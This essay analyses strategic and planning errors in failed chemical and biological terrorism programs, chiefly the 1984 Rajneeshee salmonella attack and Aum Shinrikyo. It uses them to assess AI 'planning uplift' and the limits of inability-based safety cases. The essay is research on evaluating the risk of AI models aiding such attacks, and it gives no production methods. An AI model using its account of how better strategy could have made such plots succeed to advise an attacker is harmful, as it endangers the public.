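# Strategic and planning errors in failed terrorist weapons programs, and what they imply about AI planning help

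## What counts as a planning error and as help from AI

Chemical and biological terrorism is the use, or attempted use, of toxic chemicals, toxins or disease-causing organisms (called agents) by people who act for no government. The threat has worried policymakers since the mid-1990s, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway. Several hundred plots and attacks have come to light, but very few did harm on the scale their planners wanted. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counted 546 known deaths worldwide from chemical, biological and radiological attacks between 1990 and 2024, though he thinks the true number is probably higher. Binder works at START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland that keeps the main public record of such events.

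The low toll is puzzling, because some of these groups had money, trained members and a large open scientific literature. Binder also keeps a list of 541 individuals who used or sought such weapons. He could establish the schooling of only 148 of them, but 105 of those had at least some university education, and 54 had done some postgraduate study. The list mixes ordinary criminals with terrorists, and the 393 unknowns could change these proportions, but it shows that many educated people have tried. Binder nevertheless concludes that the people behind these plots generally lacked significant chemical or biological skill, so a degree evidently didn't guarantee the right skill, and neither guarantees good judgement.

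The reasons these programs failed matter more now that anyone can consult a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, because a model can supply some of what a failed group lacked, but not all of it.

### Three explanations for failure

Writers on weapons programs often use the word "expertise" to cover three different explanations for failure: missing facts, missing tacit knowledge, and bad decisions. A collapsed wedding cake could have any of these causes. The recipe may have given the wrong oven temperature. The recipe may have been right, but the baker had never handled that kind of batter and could not feel when it was ready. Or the baker may have had a good recipe and enough skill, but decided to try the cake for the first time on the morning of the wedding. A corrected recipe would help only in the first case.

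Facts are the easiest knowledge to transfer because people can write them down. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing or by working beside experts, and it is hard to convey in writing. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, gives the Soviet anthrax weapon as an example. A Russian institute designed the weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not produce it until a team of the designers came to work with them, and adapting the process to the site then took three more years. The transfer took five years in total, even though the state program had trained people and official backing.

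Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds tacit knowledge in individuals, in teams whose members together know things that none of them knows alone, and in an organization's habits. This blurs the line between a lack of skill and a bad decision, because a manager who breaks up a working team makes a decision that destroys skill.

Researchers disagree about how much a lack of tacit knowledge still hinders non-experts. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the evidence, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) describe it as a significant obstacle, but they also report a recent analysis that calls the obstacle overstated. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley takes the opposite view from that analysis, arguing that a model's instructions are still only written facts and that a beginner cannot tell which of them are wrong. This debate is about hands-on laboratory skill. The possibility that a group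 could have all the facts and skill it needs and still choose badly gets much less attention.

A planning error is a bad decision about aims, means, order of work, checking or management that someone makes when the relevant facts are available. The last condition guards against hindsight, because almost every choice in a failed project looks foolish afterward, including reasonable gambles. To call a choice a planning error, a historian has to show that the people involved knew better at the time or could easily have found out.

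### Five kinds of planning error

Some plans use means that do not serve their aim. For example, a charity that wants to keep old people warm in winter might spend its grant on a phone app, although hardly any of its clients own a smartphone. However well the app is programmed, it will not help most of them stay warm.

Doing work in the wrong order is a planning error. For example, if a homeowner has the walls plastered before the wiring is done, the electrician has to cut them open again. Both jobs were necessary and both workers were competent, so inspecting either job on its own would reveal no fault.

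People also fail to check results. For example, a small firm moves its accounts to new software, trusts the installer's assurance that the figures transferred correctly, and discovers at the end of the year that a month of invoices is missing. By then it has paid its taxes and set its budget using the wrong totals.

Another error is to recognize a failure but learn nothing from it. For example, two friends lose money on a market stall in May and blame the rain. They bring the same stock in June, and again in July, when the weather is fine.

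Finally, secrecy or hierarchy can block correction by keeping a fact that someone knows from reaching the person who decides. In a restaurant where the chef shouts at anyone who complains, the waiters don't mention that customers are leaving their food half eaten. Engineers can't warn their company that two computer systems cannot be joined if the company hides the merger from them.

Blocked correction tends to produce the other errors, and state weapons programs are good evidence of this. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, discuss Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which traces how rigid planning, scarcity, political interference and secrecy pushed Soviet staff towards following "correct" procedure and even faking results. The roundtable also describes how frightened scientists and officials in Iraq and Libya gave their dictators unrealistic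 accounts of progress on nuclear programs, neither of which produced a bomb. The Soviet Union, however, did produce biological weapons on a very large scale, so a badly managed program can still succeed if it has a state's resources to waste, but a small group has far fewer.

Secrecy is the hardest of these to judge. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, because they have to avoid detection, most covert programs organize themselves in ways that hinder learning. This secrecy is a planning error only where leaders shut out more criticism than they had to in order to stay hidden, and outsiders working from court files and memoirs will often be unable to tell how much was necessary.

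### Uplift and inability arguments

Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with an AI model, compared with the tools otherwise available, such as a search engine. It is a difference between two probabilities:

*uplift = P(success, person with model) − P(success, person with other tools)*

Planning uplift is the part of AI uplift that comes from choosing, ordering and revising a project's steps better, as distinct from carrying them out. It need not involve secret information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in a passage that the security association ASIS International quotes, describes how a model can lower barriers by combining and interpreting information already on the internet and tailoring its advice to a particular activity. Chan and colleagues want evaluators to measure information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure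 separately, and they warn against comparing uplift figures from studies that tested different things.

This bears on a common argument that a model is safe because it lacks the capability needed to cause a given harm. This inability argument is the simplest basis for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sets out the standard steps. A red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, lists the strategies by which users or the model itself could cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model unable to do them could not carry out those strategies. The developer shows that the model fails these tasks even after training aimed at them, and that such training reliably brings out what the model can do. The argument also requires that the model stay incapable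 for as long as it is in use, and that the red team be about as good at finding strategies as real users would be.

Proxy tasks are a poor measure of the danger from a model's advice, because a model can fail a task and still make a person much more likely to succeed at it. Suppose an amateur wants to build a boat, which will float only if both the decisions and the carpentry are sound. The amateur has a 20 percent chance of deciding well and, independently, a 30 percent chance of doing the carpentry well, so the chance of a boat that floats is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percent. A model that can only give advice would score zero on any test of building a boat from start to finish. But if its advice raises the amateur's chance of deciding well to 60 percent, the chance of a boat that floats triples to 18 percent.

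The same arithmetic can support the sceptics. If the chance of adequate carpentry is only 1 percent, the advice raises the chance of success from 2 in 1,000 to 6 in 1,000. That is still a threefold increase, but the boat will almost certainly sink anyway. The importance of planning uplift therefore depends on how badly the person lacks the other things they need, and the history of failed programs is one of the few sources of evidence on that.

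Clymer and colleagues' first step already covers what users might do with a model, so anyone making a careful inability argument would have to test the model's advice to people as well as its performance alone. Testing a model alone can mislead in either direction. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, some with several language models and some with only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, because people asked poorly or made poor use of the answers, so a solo test would have overstated what the pair could do on those tasks. A solo test understates the danger when the person supplies what the model lacks, as the boatbuilder does. The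 researchers had also chosen the problems in advance, so the novices never had to decide what was worth working on, which is a large part of planning.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rest on models' inability to cause serious harm, and that developers would need other arguments once their models crossed dangerous thresholds. Developers have largely reached that point on help to novices. In 2025 several companies released models with stronger safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release on the same international report.

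A developer that can't rule out a model giving basic weapons help may still argue that the model is unable to give more advanced help. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, while saying that it could not be fully confident either way. A model reaches that threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training. The company judged that the model had not reached the higher threshold, which is for models that can stand in for the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need for a novel weapon. It relied on automated tests and a comparison with one of its stronger models, and ran no uplift trials with people for this release. Replacing a rare specialist is a different kind of help from improving an ordinary group's decisions. The higher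 threshold covers the right capability if past groups failed mainly because they lacked specialists. But if they failed because leaders ignored what their own members could have told them, a model might make a difference well before it could replace a specialist.

### How often plots have led to use

Individual cases are vivid and few, so it helps to know the base rates first. Most of them come from a START database called Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors, or POICN (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). It covers ideologically motivated attacks, failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots", the vaguest early stage. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon study of AI help with attack plans, took these counts from it:

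| | Plots with apparent intent to release an agent | Led to use | 100 or more casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 (55%) | 11 (3%) |
| Biological | 89 | 23 (26%) | 0 |

The counts exclude proto-plots with too little evidence of intent and cases in which someone had a weapon only as a threat. Four of the biological plots caused ten or more casualties.

None of the 89 biological plots hurt a hundred people, but we can't conclude from this that a biological plot is less likely than a chemical one to do so. If the plots were independent trials, zero successes would still be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with an underlying rate of up to about 3.3 percent, which is slightly above the rate for chemical plots.

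The choice of years also affects the counts, and Gupta and colleagues give no dates for theirs. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019), which introduced the database and is cited in the Amazon study, describes 517 events from 1990 to 2017. START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database* page gives the same number of events but ends the period in 2016. START has since moved the collection online and kept adding to it, and Binder reports 593 events up to 2024. All these versions begin in 1990, so they appear to exclude the 1984 attack in Oregon, in which followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant food with salmonella and made several hundred people ill. Starting the count by 1984 would raise the zero in the table to at least one.

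Detection and reporting distort the counts further. START's researchers use only public sources, and they have had to recheck earlier years because news of many plots emerges late. The United States accounts for 21 percent of all events. It also leads Binder's list of individuals, which he thinks is most likely because American courts are unusually open. A single announcement can also greatly change a country's count. China's government reported 22 events by a single group in 1998, and only two others from 1990 to 2024.

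Abandoned plots are the hardest to detect. Binder knows of 32, and in at least 12 of those the plotters switched to a conventional attack. He suspects, but cannot show, that many people who carried out conventional attacks had first considered a chemical or biological one and dropped it without anyone noticing. Mass-casualty attacks seldom go unnoticed, so missing failures would make the success rates in the table too high. Doctors may also mistake a deliberate outbreak for a natural one, which would make the rates too low.

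The events are also not independent of each other or very similar. Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda in Iraq and the Islamic State each produced a surge of attacks, and at least 122 of the 284 attacks and attempts in the current database took place during an active insurgency. Armed groups at war account for much of the 55 percent rate from plot to use, so that rate would be a poor guide to how likely a small group outside a war is to succeed.

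Of the 66 biological plots that never led to use, police stopped some, and in others the plotters gave up or could not make what they wanted. The totals do not separate these outcomes, so it is hard to draw conclusions about planning from them. Binder thinks abandoned and failed plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do, and he recommends studying individual cases in more depth.

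## The Rajneeshee salmonella attack of 1984

In September 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant food in The Dalles, the seat of Wasco County, and 751 people fell ill with salmonella. The attackers hoped to win a county election by keeping their opponents from voting, but the commune barely took part in it. A year later, the commune's leaders had fled the country.

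*Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998), a study for the US National Defense University that draws on state and federal case files, gives the fullest account of how the leaders made their decisions. Carus warns that the people most responsible never admitted their part. Most of what we know about their reasoning comes from subordinates, chiefly David Knapp, the commune's mayor, who talked to investigators after the plot came to light and had reason to play down his own role.

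### The plan to win a county

The commune's guru, Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, moved from India to a ranch in Wasco County in 1981. His followers began building a town there, Rajneeshpuram, but Oregon's strict land-use laws hindered them. In April 1982, according to the Oregon History Project, about 60 of them moved into the nearby village of Antelope to outvote its residents and take over the council. They succeeded, and Carus regards the takeover as the turning point in their relations with the county, because it offended many people who had cared little about the group until then.

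By early 1984 the commune had three opponents in government. Federal prosecutors were investigating sham marriages and might deport many members, possibly including Rajneesh. Oregon's attorney general was challenging the town's legal status. The Wasco County Court, a board of three elected commissioners, controlled the permits the commune needed. Two hostile commissioners faced re-election that November, and Carus reports that Rajneesh and his secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, who ran the commune day to day, decided to win control of the board.

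She first considered large-scale voter fraud but rejected it because investigators would uncover it too easily. The group then tried to get sympathetic candidates onto the ballot. According to *Bhagwan's Biggest Gamble* in The New Republic, the county clerk turned down one petition because it had too few valid signatures and the other because the candidate had registered to vote twice under different names.

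The leaders also settled on a plan with two parts. They would bus in homeless people from cities across the country and register them as voters, and they would make other residents too sick to vote. The September poisonings were a trial run for the second part, as both Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election* and McCormack's *Apocalypse Here* describe them. Offbeat Oregon, a popular history site, instead presents the poisoning as a fallback after the state had stopped the new voters from registering. That order is wrong, because the state did not act until October.

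The county had about 20,000 people. The commune had about 1,700 regular residents, and the homeless program may have added 3,500 at its height, for a bloc of roughly 5,200 votes at most. If 8,000 other residents would otherwise have voted against the commune, its leaders would have had to keep about 2,800 of them at home on a single day, nearly four times as many people as fell ill over several weeks in September. A split opposition would have lowered that number, but the commune was doing a great deal to unite its opponents.

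### How the parts of the plan collided

On September 6 the commune announced the busing program, called Share-A-Home, as a charity. Four days later the first wave of illness began in The Dalles, and a much larger one followed on September 22. The poisoning depended on nobody suspecting the commune, yet its leaders ran it at the same time as a busing program that was bound to attract attention in a county of 20,000 people. Two of the three county commissioners had already fallen ill after drinking water at Rajneeshpuram on August 29. They were the two who had criticized the commune, and one of them spent two days in hospital. Sheela was also openly hostile. Newspapers on September 19 quoted her saying that the county was "so bigoted it deserves to be taken over."

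The county's residents organized. *Rajneesh foes sustain efforts* (Associated Press, 1984) reports that one group wanted several thousand people from elsewhere in Oregon to register in Wasco County and cancel out the newcomers' votes, although state officials warned that this was illegal. A congressional candidate complained to the Federal Election Commission. HeraldNet's *Bioterror attack haunts town* reports that many residents suspected a plot and later voted in record numbers. The poisoning was meant to keep people from the polls, but high turnout followed, and it is impossible to say how much of it was due to the poisoning and how much to the busing in of newcomers.

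Share-A-Home was also failing internally. The New Republic puts its cost at more than $1 million. On September 21 Sheela berated the guests at a mass meeting, and 225 of them left for the nearest bus depot. Some told reporters that the commune withheld food and bedding from anyone who refused to register to vote.

On October 10 the county clerk, Sue Proffitt, stopped all voter registration, citing the probability of fraud. Norma Paulus, Oregon's secretary of state, then required new applicants to attend hearings. The Oregon Daily Emerald (1984) reported that the most contested question at these hearings was whether an applicant intended to stay in the county after the election. The commune had weakened its case on this point by promising recruits a free ticket home if they did not settle in.

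The commune delivered more than 3,000 voter registration cards anyway. About 200 applicants came to the first hearing, on October 23, and officials accepted 14 of them. Three days later, the only Rajneeshee who had publicly declared a run for the county board withdrew. On election day, 249 residents of Rajneeshpuram voted, but almost none of them voted in the county, state or federal races.

The leaders never carried out the poisoning planned for November. Carus says they had given up on taking control of the county by early October, when publicity and legal pressure made it clear they would fail. That date seems slightly early for the election effort as a whole, since registration cards were still arriving in mid-October. Neither Carus nor Pacific University suggests that the group had lost the ability to make people ill, but with its new voters shut out and no candidate left, a second outbreak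 could not have won it control of the board.

### The missed cause

Health officials knew within days that the outbreak was serious, but they did not work out what had caused it. A diner called the county health department on September 17, the state laboratory identified salmonella four days later, and the federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC) joined the investigation on September 25. Interviews pointed strongly to restaurant salad bars. The investigators traced the ingredients to their suppliers but found nothing in common, and they found no salmonella in the town's water.

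The remaining possible source was the restaurant staff. About 100 of the 325 food handlers had become infected, and most of the officials involved came to believe that these workers had spread the infection. According to Carus, a state official issued a report that blamed unsanitary practices and dismissed the allegations of deliberate contamination.

The theory left important facts unexplained, as Oregon congressman Weaver (1985) pointed out in the House of Representatives in February 1985. In *The town that was poisoned*, he asked how workers at ten restaurants had all caught the same infection at about the same time. He also described a restaurant where the same staff prepared the same food for private banquets and the main dining room, but nobody who ate only at a banquet fell ill. Weaver concluded that someone had poisoned the town, and he described the commune at length without directly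 accusing it.

Weaver was right, but the officials' mistake is understandable. Nobody had claimed responsibility, and the workers really were infected. Weaver conceded that he had no direct evidence and thought it was not the health authorities' job to infer a crime from circumstances. He based part of his case on the commune's hostility to its neighbors, which an epidemiologist would have been right to treat with caution in a county where tensions were so high.

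The cause of the outbreak became clear as the commune collapsed. Sheela and several aides fled to Europe in September 1985. On September 16, Rajneesh accused her at a press conference of causing the outbreak, according to The New Republic's *Bhagwan's Final Year*. Police searched the commune's medical laboratory on October 2, and Knapp and other members began to talk. Renfrow's state police report, *Rajneeshpuram Investigation Events in Europe*, records that Sheela and Ma Anand Puja, the nurse who ran the commune's medical services, were arrested in West Germany that autumn.

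Twenty-five followers were convicted of crimes including arson, wiretapping and immigration fraud, according to OPB's *Oregon Experience*. Sheela went to prison, but the federal poisoning case never came to trial, so prosecutors did not have to prove who had ordered what. Rajneesh's own part remains uncertain. Knapp said Sheela had told him that Rajneesh thought it best not to hurt people, but not to worry if a few died. This account is second-hand, Knapp was in legal trouble when he gave it, and Sheela had good reason to claim Rajneesh's approval.

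The first official account of the attack, by Thomas Török and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA, did not appear until 1997. For more than a decade, anyone studying such attacks had to rely on accounts that Carus found often inaccurate and always incomplete.

### In what sense the program failed

The program succeeded if judged by the number of people it hurt. Aum Shinrikyo, which had far more money and trained scientists, is not known to have made anyone ill in its biological attacks. The Rajneeshees also hid their responsibility for a year. But they won no seats, and the takeover attempt hastened the end of a commune in which they had invested more than $50 million.

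A group can therefore succeed at causing harm and still fail to achieve its aim. The Rajneeshees failed mostly because they planned badly, and their clearest error was choosing means that didn't serve their aim. Even winning the county election outright would have left the commune facing the federal immigration case and the attorney general's lawsuit, neither of which the county controlled.

The leaders evidently knew better at the time on at least one point. Sheela had rejected voter fraud because investigators would see through it, and much the same objection applied to Share-A-Home, which was far more visible. The leaders may have believed that Share-A-Home was legal, since Oregon required only 20 days' residence, and they could hardly have foreseen that a county clerk would stop registration altogether. But after Antelope they had good reason to expect a hostile response.

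The commune also timed its steps poorly. It began importing voters before it had secured a place on the ballot for a candidate they could vote for, and it held its trial poisoning seven weeks before the election, which gave the county time to become suspicious. The trial showed that the group could make people ill, but not that illness would change the election result.

The leaders also could not fully trust the reports they received. Puja sent one follower to contaminate food at schools and nursing homes, but the follower got rid of the material and told her superiors that she had done as they asked. Lying was safer than refusing, because Sheela could expel anyone who opposed her.

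The evidence that hierarchy blocked correction is mixed. Knapp objected to one of Puja's proposals because investigators might trace it to the commune. Sheela told him not to be so paranoid, but the leaders still dropped the idea. In one passage Carus states that they feared attracting too much attention. In another he says there is no record of why they dropped it, though they probably heeded Knapp. So some criticism apparently got through. The recorded objections concern the risk of being caught or the danger of the organism. Carus doesn't record anyone warning Sheela that the plan would turn the whole county against her, so she may never have heard that objection.

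The leaders did stop after the failure. But in February 1985 Sheela was promising a new plan that would "top the Share-A-Home program," so she seems not to have regarded that program as a disaster.

### What an adviser could have told them

Sheela could have identified many of the plan's flaws from public information. A competent adviser with no knowledge of biology could have told her how many votes she was likely to need, which of the commune's legal troubles the county board had no power over, and how people had reacted to the takeover of Antelope. The commune also had a large team of skilled lawyers who could have explained what a residence test would involve, but it is unknown whether she consulted them about it.

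No adviser could have promised Sheela that officials would step in, or told her which followers were lying about their work. An adviser can also usually answer only the question it is asked. Sheela and her circle asked how to win control of the county, and later how to make its voters ill, but not whether the commune would be safer if it left the county alone, which mattered most to its survival. An adviser who answered only their questions might have helped them hurt more people without helping them keep their town. Challenging the aim would have been better advice, but Sheela tolerated no opposition and answered only to Rajneesh.

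## Aum Shinrikyo's biological and chemical weapons programs

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, tried to make biological and chemical weapons from 1990 to 1995. Its chemical attacks killed more than 20 people, 13 of them in the Tokyo subway on March 20, 1995, but its biological attacks are not known to have harmed anyone. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, and the same small circle of aides ran both programs, with the same money and in much the same years. Bad leadership alone therefore can't explain why only the chemical program killed people, which makes Aum an unusually good case for telling poor decisions apart from a lack of skill.

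Aum's failure with biological weapons has long puzzled researchers. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, noted that the group had impressive resources and dedicated staff, and that no other group had tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents. But for years nobody questioned the people involved in detail, and Japanese investigators concentrated on evidence for the nerve-agent trials.

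That changed with *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, began interviewing members in a Tokyo prison in 2008 and later returned with a team of scientists and terrorism specialists. A revised edition followed a year after the first, and its Japanese version, *オウム真理教* (2012), lists 25 interviews, 20 of them with two men: Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, and Masami Tsuchiya, the group's best chemist. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological program, refused to talk, so the account of his failure comes mostly from these two colleagues, one of whom had been his rival.

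Prison visits lasted an hour at most, and the prison allowed no recording. The conversations mixed Japanese and English, and only two of the researchers spoke Japanese. The team thinks most of its informants were honest, but warns that they forgot things and were sometimes misinformed. In 2011 the team believed that Aum's chemical factory had produced a little nerve agent, but in 2012 it concluded that the factory had never produced any.

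Researchers can no longer repeat most of the interviews. An assassin killed Hideo Murai, who oversaw the weapons work, while police were still investigating, according to *A Pivotal Year*, an account of 1995 by a journalist who covered the trials. Asahara never spoke clearly about his motives in court (The Japan Times, 2018), and Japan hanged him and 12 followers in July 2018. *The Aum Shinrikyō Executions and a Society in Denial* (Mori) names Nakagawa among them, and Endo and Tsuchiya died on the same day as he did.

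*Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by the weapons proliferation specialist Philipp Bleek, examines the biological evidence most closely. Bleek worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, so his analysis is not fully independent of it, but he puts more emphasis on how many things went wrong at once.

### Asahara and the turn to violence

Asahara was born Chizuo Matsumoto in 1955, to a poor family, and lost most of his sight to glaucoma. He became an acupuncturist, failed to get into university, and opened a small yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984. Within about a year he was telling his students that he had a mission to save the world. The group took the name Aum Shinrikyo in 1987, when it had about 1,300 members. It had about 4,000 by the end of 1989, and Bleek puts its Japanese membership in 1995 at about 10,000. He also cites an estimate by US Senate investigators that it had more than $1 billion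 in total resources by then.

Several of the young recruits had studied science. Murai had trained in astrophysics and done research at a steel company, Endo had been a graduate student in virology, and Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry. They joined for yoga and for religious experiences they could not explain, and Asahara promoted them for their devotion. He taught that he alone was fully enlightened, and his followers treated his orders as the will of a god, even when they could not understand them.

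Aum's violence began after an accidental death. In September 1988, while Aum was seeking legal recognition as a religion, a follower drowned during a religious exercise. Asahara asked his senior aides for their opinions but made it clear that he wanted to hide the death. None disagreed, and they burned the body. Early the next year, a friend of the dead man who knew what had happened decided to leave Aum, and Asahara had him killed. Asahara then justified the killing by teaching that an enlightened person may kill someone who is storing up bad karma, because death will give the victim a better rebirth.

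In the autumn of 1989 Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for families who had lost children to the group, threatened to expose it. Asahara ordered his death. The killers planned to catch him on his way home from work and make his death look natural, but the day they chose was a public holiday, and he was at home. They broke in during the night and murdered him, his wife and their one-year-old son, so the deaths could not pass as natural. Searchers later found an Aum badge in the apartment. Danzig and colleagues see the killings as a preview of the weapons programs, because the planning was careless, the results were crude but real, and the police were slow to follow up.

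Nakagawa took part in those murders and became depressed. Asahara had him shut in a cell for a month, with videos of his sermons playing day and night. About 20 years later, Nakagawa told the researchers that this had strengthened his trust in Asahara. Toshihiro Ouchi, who had helped kill the would-be defector, testified that Asahara always assigned crimes to several people together, and that each of them assumed someone else would object if anything was wrong. Assigning crimes this way helped keep doubts from reaching Asahara.

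Aum also tried to gain power legally. In February 1990 Asahara and 24 others ran for parliament, at a cost of about $7 million. All 25 candidates lost, and Asahara received only 1,783 of roughly half a million votes. He had already reasoned that a defeat would be a sign from heaven to begin the destruction.

### Five years of biological attacks

The choice of botulinum toxin dated from the planning of Sakamoto's murder, when Asahara asked what the strongest poison was and Murai named the toxin. The group had none and killed Sakamoto and his family by other means, but after the election Asahara told Endo, Murai and two others to get it. Danzig and colleagues found no sign of a strategy in this choice or in later ones. They thought the leaders were attracted to the weapons themselves, and they report a comparison of Asahara and his scientists to children in a schoolyard who lose interest in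 a toy when it gets difficult and run to the next one.

The group moved quickly after the February election. By the researchers' timeline, it was producing material and attacking people with it between March and July. It made 20 to 40 releases against targets including parliament, the Imperial Palace, an airport, two US naval bases and the headquarters of a rival religion. Nobody fell ill, and nobody outside the group noticed the attacks.

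The material was harmless, and people inside Aum had good reason to suspect so. One member fell into a vat of it, nearly drowned, and showed no symptoms. Nakagawa's tests found no poisonous effect, although the results left him with a little doubt. The researchers don't say whether he finished these tests before the attacks, so the leaders may not yet have known in the spring. By late summer they could see that dozens of releases had hurt no one. Some blamed the material, others blamed the equipment or the weather, and they never settled the question.

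The movement as a whole still did well in these months. Asahara had warned his followers of a coming disaster and summoned them to a seminar on a remote island, where he said they would be safe. About 1,000 people came, and many of them decided to give up their ordinary lives and join the group full time. A company whose product had failed this completely would probably have lost money and perhaps its managers, but Asahara had no customers to answer to and gained recruits despite the failure.

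The police interrupted the weapons work without knowing it existed. In October 1990 they arrested three Aum leaders for fraud over the purchase of land in the village of Namino, where Aum was secretly preparing to make chemical weapons. The leaders expected a raid and got rid of all traces of the chemical and biological programs. The three spent about 50 days in custody, and quarrels with the villagers then took up much of the leaders' time. The leaders did most of the weapons work themselves, so it stopped.

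Endo started again in 1992, this time with anthrax. Late that year Asahara turned back to military plans in earnest, and no one has been able to explain why. Fumihiro Joyu, who handled the group's foreign affairs, couldn't point to any event that prompted the change, and Nakagawa said that everything depended on Asahara's mood. Joyu remembered a meeting in early 1993 at which they discussed guns, nuclear weapons and missiles, then UFOs and plasma rays. Asahara encouraged them to read science fiction for ideas. Several teams then began work at the same time. Aum bought land in Australia in the hope of finding uranium, and according to Bleek, members went to an archive in Serbia to look for Nikola Tesla's writings on machines that cause earthquakes.

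As in its earlier work, the group expanded anthrax production before anyone had shown that the product could hurt people. In the summer of 1993 it released some from one of its buildings in Tokyo, and the smell was so bad that neighbors complained and the police came. Aum moved the operation to its compound near Mount Fuji and made 10 to 20 more releases that July and August. Again, nobody is known to have fallen ill.

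Nakagawa and another senior member, Kiyohide Hayakawa, separately told Danzig and colleagues that by then they had suspected the material was harmless, because they and others had accidentally inhaled some without getting sick. Endo maintained that his product was good and that the equipment had spoiled it. He had once invited Joyu to look through a microscope at what he presented as proof of success, but Joyu's degree was in telecommunications, so he had little basis for doubting him.

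After three years of failure, Asahara lost faith in the biological program. According to Bleek, he concluded that American officials had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time. Someone on his own staff was more obviously responsible for the failure.

Aum kept attacking people with botulinum toxin, on and off for five years, without ever having evidence that it worked. In November 1993 the group tried to kill Daisaku Ikeda, the leader of a rival religion, with both nerve agent and botulinum toxin in the same attack. Danzig and colleagues could see no benefit in adding the toxin, and they think Endo wanted to be able to claim part of the credit. Aum tried the toxin again on a hostile lawyer in November 1994, and in a subway station on March 15, 1995, five days before its nerve-agent attack on the subway.

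These attacks are hard to count. Nakagawa pointed out that the 1990 releases could count as 20 to 40 attacks, as a single series, or as no attack at all, because they contained no effective poison. The choice affects the base rates discussed earlier. Those counts include only 23 biological plots that led to use, so listing each of Aum's releases separately could double the total.

### Explanations for the biological failure

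Danzig's explanation begins with Endo, who had studied viruses and cut short his training to join Aum, but then had to work with bacteria. When Danzig presented the study, he said, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Endo could read the scientific literature, but he lacked the tacit knowledge the work required, and nobody else in the group could teach him.

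Danzig and colleagues attribute Endo's high rank largely to his religious standing and his talent for raising money. He proposed a ritual in which new followers paid thousands of dollars to drink a vial of Asahara's blood. Once he had that rank, his program kept its funding however badly it did. Because the work was secret, the leaders could not advertise for someone better or ask an outside expert why the last attempt had failed. They gave each sensitive task to whichever of roughly a dozen trusted people seemed the closest fit. The lack of skill was therefore partly a result of how the leaders chose people.

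Bleek argues that the failure was overdetermined, meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough to produce it. If the group had got past one obstacle, he thinks, it would very likely have run into another. On this view, it makes little sense to blame the failure on a single mistake, and correcting one would probably have changed nothing.

This argument is persuasive, but the obstacles were not independent. Haste, secrecy and an unwillingness to question Endo contributed to several of them, so changing how the group worked might have affected more than one. Bleek seems to accept something similar, writing that the group's bungling contributed as much to its struggles as the inherent difficulty of the task did, and that future groups might be less inept. Still, better management can help a team see that it lacks a skill without giving it that skill. Asahara would have learned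 from an honest check in 1990 that his weapon was harmless, and he would then have had to decide whether to continue.

Other writers have offered different accounts of why the anthrax did no harm. Some think the group made a simple mix-up, while others think it meant the releases only as a rehearsal or that someone sabotaged the work. Danzig and colleagues suspect that Endo attempted something too difficult for him and convinced the rest of the group that he had succeeded, though they admit the evidence for this is fragmentary. If they are right, the others knew about the problem but wrongly trusted Endo's claim to have solved it.

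Neither the researchers nor Aum's surviving leaders could say where the work went wrong. Endo might have told them, or he might have kept blaming the equipment. He left no account of what he believed he was doing or what he would have asked a chatbot, so it is hard to assess some people's claim that one would have corrected him.

### The chemical program

Tsuchiya was better suited to his job than Endo was to his, but had far less power. He joined the group full time in 1991, and Murai set up a small laboratory for him in late 1992. By Tsuchiya's account, Murai came back from a trip to Russia in June 1993, told him that enemies might attack Aum with chemical weapons, and asked him to prepare a defense. In July, Tsuchiya made a small amount of sarin, a nerve agent. He said he had not realized the work was meant for anything illegal. He had an obvious motive to say so at his trial, but less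 of one when the researchers met him after his conviction.

Murai reacted to this small success by ordering industrial-scale production, though Tsuchiya said he was reluctant. The factory building already stood when Murai and his colleagues began to design what would go inside it. They started buying materials for full production in August and declared the factory complete in September. About 100 members eventually worked there, and the United Nations later estimated that the building and its contents had cost $30 million.

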